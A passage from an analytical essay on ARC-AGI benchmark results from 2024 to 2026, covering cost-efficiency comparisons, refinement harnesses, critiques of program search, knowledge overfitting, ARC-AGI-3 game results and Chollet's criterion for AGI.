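| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| Released o3, high effort | June 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 79.5% | $0.30 |

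By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%.

ARC Prize made its own cost comparison with o3-preview when GPT-5.2 came out. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves SOTA on ARC-AGI with 390X Efficiency Boost* (2025) reports $11.64 per task for the new model against an estimated $4,500 for o3-preview, an improvement of about 390 times. That figure depends on the price assumed for o3-preview, and would be about 290 at o1's price and nearly 3,000 at o1-pro's. ARC Prize had switched to the lower o3-pro price only the day before OpenAI announced GPT-5.2.

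GPT-5.1 had earlier scored 72.8% at $0.67 per task. Aigazine's *GPT-5.1 delivers 300× cost reduction over o3-preview with 72.8% benchmark score* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the improvement "nuts". The 300-fold figure uses the $200 estimate for o3-preview. With $27 instead, the reduction is about 40-fold rather than 300, and GPT-5.1's score is slightly lower than o3-preview's.

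Comparing token counts checks the saving without relying on o3's price. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, so $11.64 buys at most about 69,000. The larger o3-preview run used 57 million per task, over 800 times as many. GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost about twice as much as o3-pro's, so nearly all of the saving came from generating fewer tokens, unless GPT-5.2 Pro does a lot of work that OpenAI doesn't bill for.

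These figures exclude the cost of training. A developer can make a model cheaper to run on ARC by training it more on similar puzzles beforehand, but that would not count as greater intelligence under Chollet's definition. The forecast was about economics and was correct, but it is harder to tell from the later models' costs whether they had also become more efficient at learning.

### Buying accuracy with Poetiq's system

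Later developers could also raise accuracy by using more computation. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro, and Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles, from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. Poetiq got similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

Poetiq paid 38 times as much to gain 23 points, or about 4.4 points per doubling of cost, compared with 1.6 per doubling of compute for o3-preview. The comparison is rough because the two systems started from different scores on different puzzles. But a refinement loop may well make better use of its budget, because it can learn from a failed attempt, while independent samples start from scratch.

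In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task without Poetiq's loop, almost matching the loop's earlier accuracy at about one-sixteenth of the cost. Poetiq then added its loop to GPT-5.2 and reported 75%, though this result had not yet been officially tested on the semi-private set. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's objection that the method is specific to ARC and might not transfer to real problems. ARC Prize (2025) also considered the loops it had seen to be domain-specific, but expected developers to build more general ones wherever a system could check its answers.

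Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that reaching the accuracy needed for the competition's grand prize was now mainly an engineering problem, while the required efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The contest allows $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. GPT-5.2 Thinking cost $1.90 per task, more than four times that budget, and its accuracy was well short of the 85% needed to win. But it came much closer to the budget than Poetiq's system, which cost $31 per task, and did so without any obvious new idea.

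## Fluid intelligence and the ARC-AGI-2 results

Chollet thought o3 had some fluid intelligence, while earlier language models had practically none. In a Bluesky post on 6 January 2025, he wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design, so a system that fails it can hardly adapt to unfamiliar problems at all. A system that passes has "non-zero fluid intelligence", because it must be doing something besides applying memorised skills. But passing is little evidence of how much fluid intelligence the system has, or how close it is to a person.

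Chollet gave no pass mark, but the results of the first public contest suggest one. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the best entry in 2020 scored 20% on the private set, while 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry, mostly through brute-force program search. A system may therefore be able to score up to about 50% without fluid intelligence. o1 scored below that, at 35%, and both of o3-preview's scores were well above it. The comparison is rough because these models took the semi-private test rather than the private one.

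### Can trying known operations explain o3's score?

Also in January 2025, Pfister and Jud of Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted earlier ARC contests, published *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI*. They attributed o3's score to knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence.

Pfister and Jud argue that program search can solve ARC tasks with enough computing power, because a programmer can write Core Knowledge down as a small, fixed set of operations on grids, and every rule is some combination of these. The solver never has to work out how to represent the problem, which they consider the harder part of most problems.

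Pfister and Jud say that outside ARC, people rarely get a list of the relevant operations, and a wrong attempt can do damage. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink. A robot can practice in a simulation, but only if its designers already understand the setting well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud conclude that trying large numbers of known operations can't be a basis for AGI.

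Pfister and Jud are largely right about ARC-AGI-1, as the 49% shows, but they are less convincing about o3, where their account comes from Chollet's speculation about a search through "program space". o3-preview solved three-quarters of the tasks with six samples each. A sample of 56,000 tokens can hold dozens or perhaps hundreds of ideas, but not hundreds of millions of combinations, so something had to pick out the promising ones. Pfister and Jud would call that ability knowledge, but a system that knows which operations suit an unfamiliar puzzle already has much of what Chollet means by fluid intelligence.

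Their conclusion also goes further than their own definition supports. Under that definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little prior knowledge, so an inefficient solver of one kind of puzzle has a little intelligence rather than none. That is close to Chollet's position, and he had also said that o3 was not AGI.

A harder set of puzzles in the same format is a better test of the argument. A solver would still know the operations and could still check programs against the examples, but the rules would be longer. With 50 operations there are nearly 100 quadrillion ten-step programs, so blind trial should fail quickly as the rules get longer.

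### How ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released such a set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, after more than three years of work. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, the ten colours and the limit to Core Knowledge, but its rules are harder to find by brute force. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single rule, such as "objects fall down". In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to place them in order. Some tasks define symbols within the puzzle, or change how a rule applies depending on context.

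ARC Prize also wanted better evidence that people could solve the tasks. Only two people had tested the original private set. For ARC-AGI-2, 407 people worked through candidate tasks in person. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, of which 62% succeeded, and the median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes. Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted who did well, which suggests that the tasks don't depend on specialist knowledge.

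ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 because it kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. A typical person would score much lower. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, gives the average human score as 60%.

### The released o3 scores under 3%

In December 2024, Chollet said that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even at high compute. Four months later, ARC Prize tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort, but only 1.9% and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. At high effort, it often returned no answer. It responded to only 15 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks and got 6% of those right, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard.

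The result fits the forecast but doesn't really test it, because the released model differed from o3-preview in having less test-time compute and no direct training on ARC tasks. OpenAI had also added image processing and tuned it for chat, which may have changed its strengths. If o3-preview's best score of 87.5% had fallen in the same proportion as the released model's, it would have been about 5%. This estimate is rough because extra samples might have helped more on one set than on the other.

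Scores this low don't show much about ability, since Chollet and his co-authors regard anything under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as probably noise. The released o3 could have had a little fluid intelligence that was too weak for these tasks, as Chollet would say. Or, as Pfister and Jud would say, it could have been combining familiar operations and become less likely to find the right combination as the combinations grew longer.

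Program search did no better at first. The 2020 contest winner scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. But a more selective search can solve some of the harder tasks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network. It evolves programs, favours short ones that explain the examples, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. So Pfister and Jud's argument still holds for a minority of ARC-AGI-2, even without a language model to supply the ideas, but it leaves most of the benchmark unexplained.

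### From 3% to 95.8%

Language models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, at 37.6%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. In November 2026, 20 months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

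| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | 17% | 1.6% |
| 2024 contest winner | 56% | 2.5% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (by February 2026) | 93% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (by February 2026) | 96% | 84.6% |

Vahdati and colleagues say that methods of all kinds lose half to two-thirds of their score between the two versions, which they take as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining known ideas in new ways. The early systems in the table lost far more. The best models of early 2026 lost much less, with Opus 4.6 losing about a quarter of its score and Deep Think about an eighth. A fundamental limit should not have shrunk so fast, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score shows little sign of one.

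The Kaggle contest is in some ways a stricter test because its tasks are private and its hardware is limited. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. According to Chollet and colleagues, the winning team, NVARC, relied on test-time training, in which a system adjusts its network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering. The team also generated large amounts of synthetic training data. The runner-up used a model that fills in a masked grid and then repeatedly revises its answer.

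*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with a score of 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark for the grand prize. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but doesn't explain how Chen's system combined them, though all the winning code is public. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than the best score on the private set a year earlier.

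Chen's score is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's view in January that efficient solutions still needed new scientific ideas. Either someone found those ideas within eleven months or engineering went further than ARC Prize expected. Researchers should be able to tell which from the published code, especially by checking how much ARC-like data the winners trained on.

### Reasoning or practice?

Chollet and colleagues argue that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are no longer new to the models, which would make high scores weaker evidence of fluid intelligence. They say models now reason well when their training covers the subject and the answers can be checked. They think human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

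A model usually overfits by memorising the training examples and failing on new ones. A private test set protects against this, but not against what Chollet and colleagues call knowledge overfitting. If the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, a model trained on a lot of ARC-like material can solve the private ones without having seen them. In Chollet's 2019 formula, this training lowers a task's generalisation difficulty even though the task stays the same.

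ARC Prize concluded that Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned from a good deal of ARC data, by accident or by design. ARC Prize had given the model grids of plain digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much learning from ARC data had raised the model's score.

The colour names show that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which isn't surprising for a widely discussed public benchmark, but they don't show that this training explains its score. A researcher could learn more by swapping the digits at random, or replacing them with letters, and retesting the model. Most of the rules would still apply. A large drop in score would mean that the model depended on the familiar format, though a stable score wouldn't rule out training on the same kinds of rule.

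The contest entries give clearer evidence of heavy practice. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. By contrast, CompressARC is a tiny network that starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, looking for the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. So some ARC tasks need no practice, but the gap between 4% and 24% suggests that practice helps a lot.

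### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the benchmark, from March 2026, was a good test of ARC Prize's claim because the format was new. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover the rules and goal of a game by making moves. The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A model gets 100% if it is at least as efficient as people on every level.

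ARC-AGI-3 also addresses much of Pfister and Jud's objection. Players can't check a whole solution against worked examples, they aren't given a representation of the problem, and wasted moves lower their score.

The first results supported both criticisms. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch as 0.51%. Deep Think had already reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at the grid puzzles had apparently not carried over to the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%.

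Part of the problem, however, was memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condensing long sessions to fit its context window. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

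Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, test it against past moves and use it to plan. This is close to the program search Chollet recommends. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the method scored about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. But developers can study the public games in advance, so this score is weaker evidence than one on unpublished games would be.

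The unpublished games soon became much easier for models too. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on them in both its standard setup and an adapted one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Faisal reports the later results.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
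| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the software around it. The title overstates the case. In the standard setup, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol had in July, so the model itself must have been much better at these games. The adapted setup doesn't include the rules either, and only lets the model remember what it has worked out, as a human player would. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapted one is fairer for comparing models with people.

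Astra also used its moves efficiently, which counts against the idea that such models succeed only by trying a massive number of possibilities. It may have tried many rules in its reasoning, but it first had to build a model of an unfamiliar game, the step Pfister and Jud said ARC left out. The games are still a narrow sample of the worlds Pfister and Jud had in mind, which included a simulated Mars and a four-dimensional universe.

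ARC Prize could reply that developers had eight months to train on the public games and others like them. That may be part of the explanation. If knowledge is most of the explanation, models should fail at each new format at first and improve only after developers have had time to prepare. Results on ARC-AGI-3 roughly followed that pattern, although the memory problem makes the initial failure look worse than it was.

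### Chollet's criterion for AGI

Chollet proposed his own criterion for AGI in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A model can't meet this criterion just by beating an existing benchmark, because someone may still be able to build another. Chollet and colleagues applied the criterion in their January 2026 report and concluded that AGI had not arrived. Results from ARC-AGI-3 supported this conclusion two months later, as people could solve all the games while models could solve almost none.

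The same report said that AI still needed a way to separate reasoning from knowledge, and that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. The report is a better guide to Chollet's recent views than his remark that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated that remark in the autumn, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet made it in June 2024, before o3 existed.

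By December 2026, ARC Prize had narrowed what it wanted to measure. According to Faisal, it said that AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally, and cited the new proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. ARC Prize thinks AI still lacks invention, meaning the creation of new ideas rather than the use of known ones, and plans to test for it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

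In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, but denied that success on ARC proves AGI. He expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are harder to check. Chollet's criterion also covers such tasks, since it isn't limited to puzzles on a screen.

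By Chollet's criterion, AGI has not been shown to exist, but the existing ARC sets no longer provide much evidence against it. People can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, and so can GPT-6.2 Astra when it has access to its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-4 could supply a new counterexample only if ordinary people find it easy, and most people don't find it easy to invent something. If people also do badly, a low AI score won't count as evidence against AGI, so ARC Prize will need to test people at least as thoroughly as it did for ARC-AGI-2.
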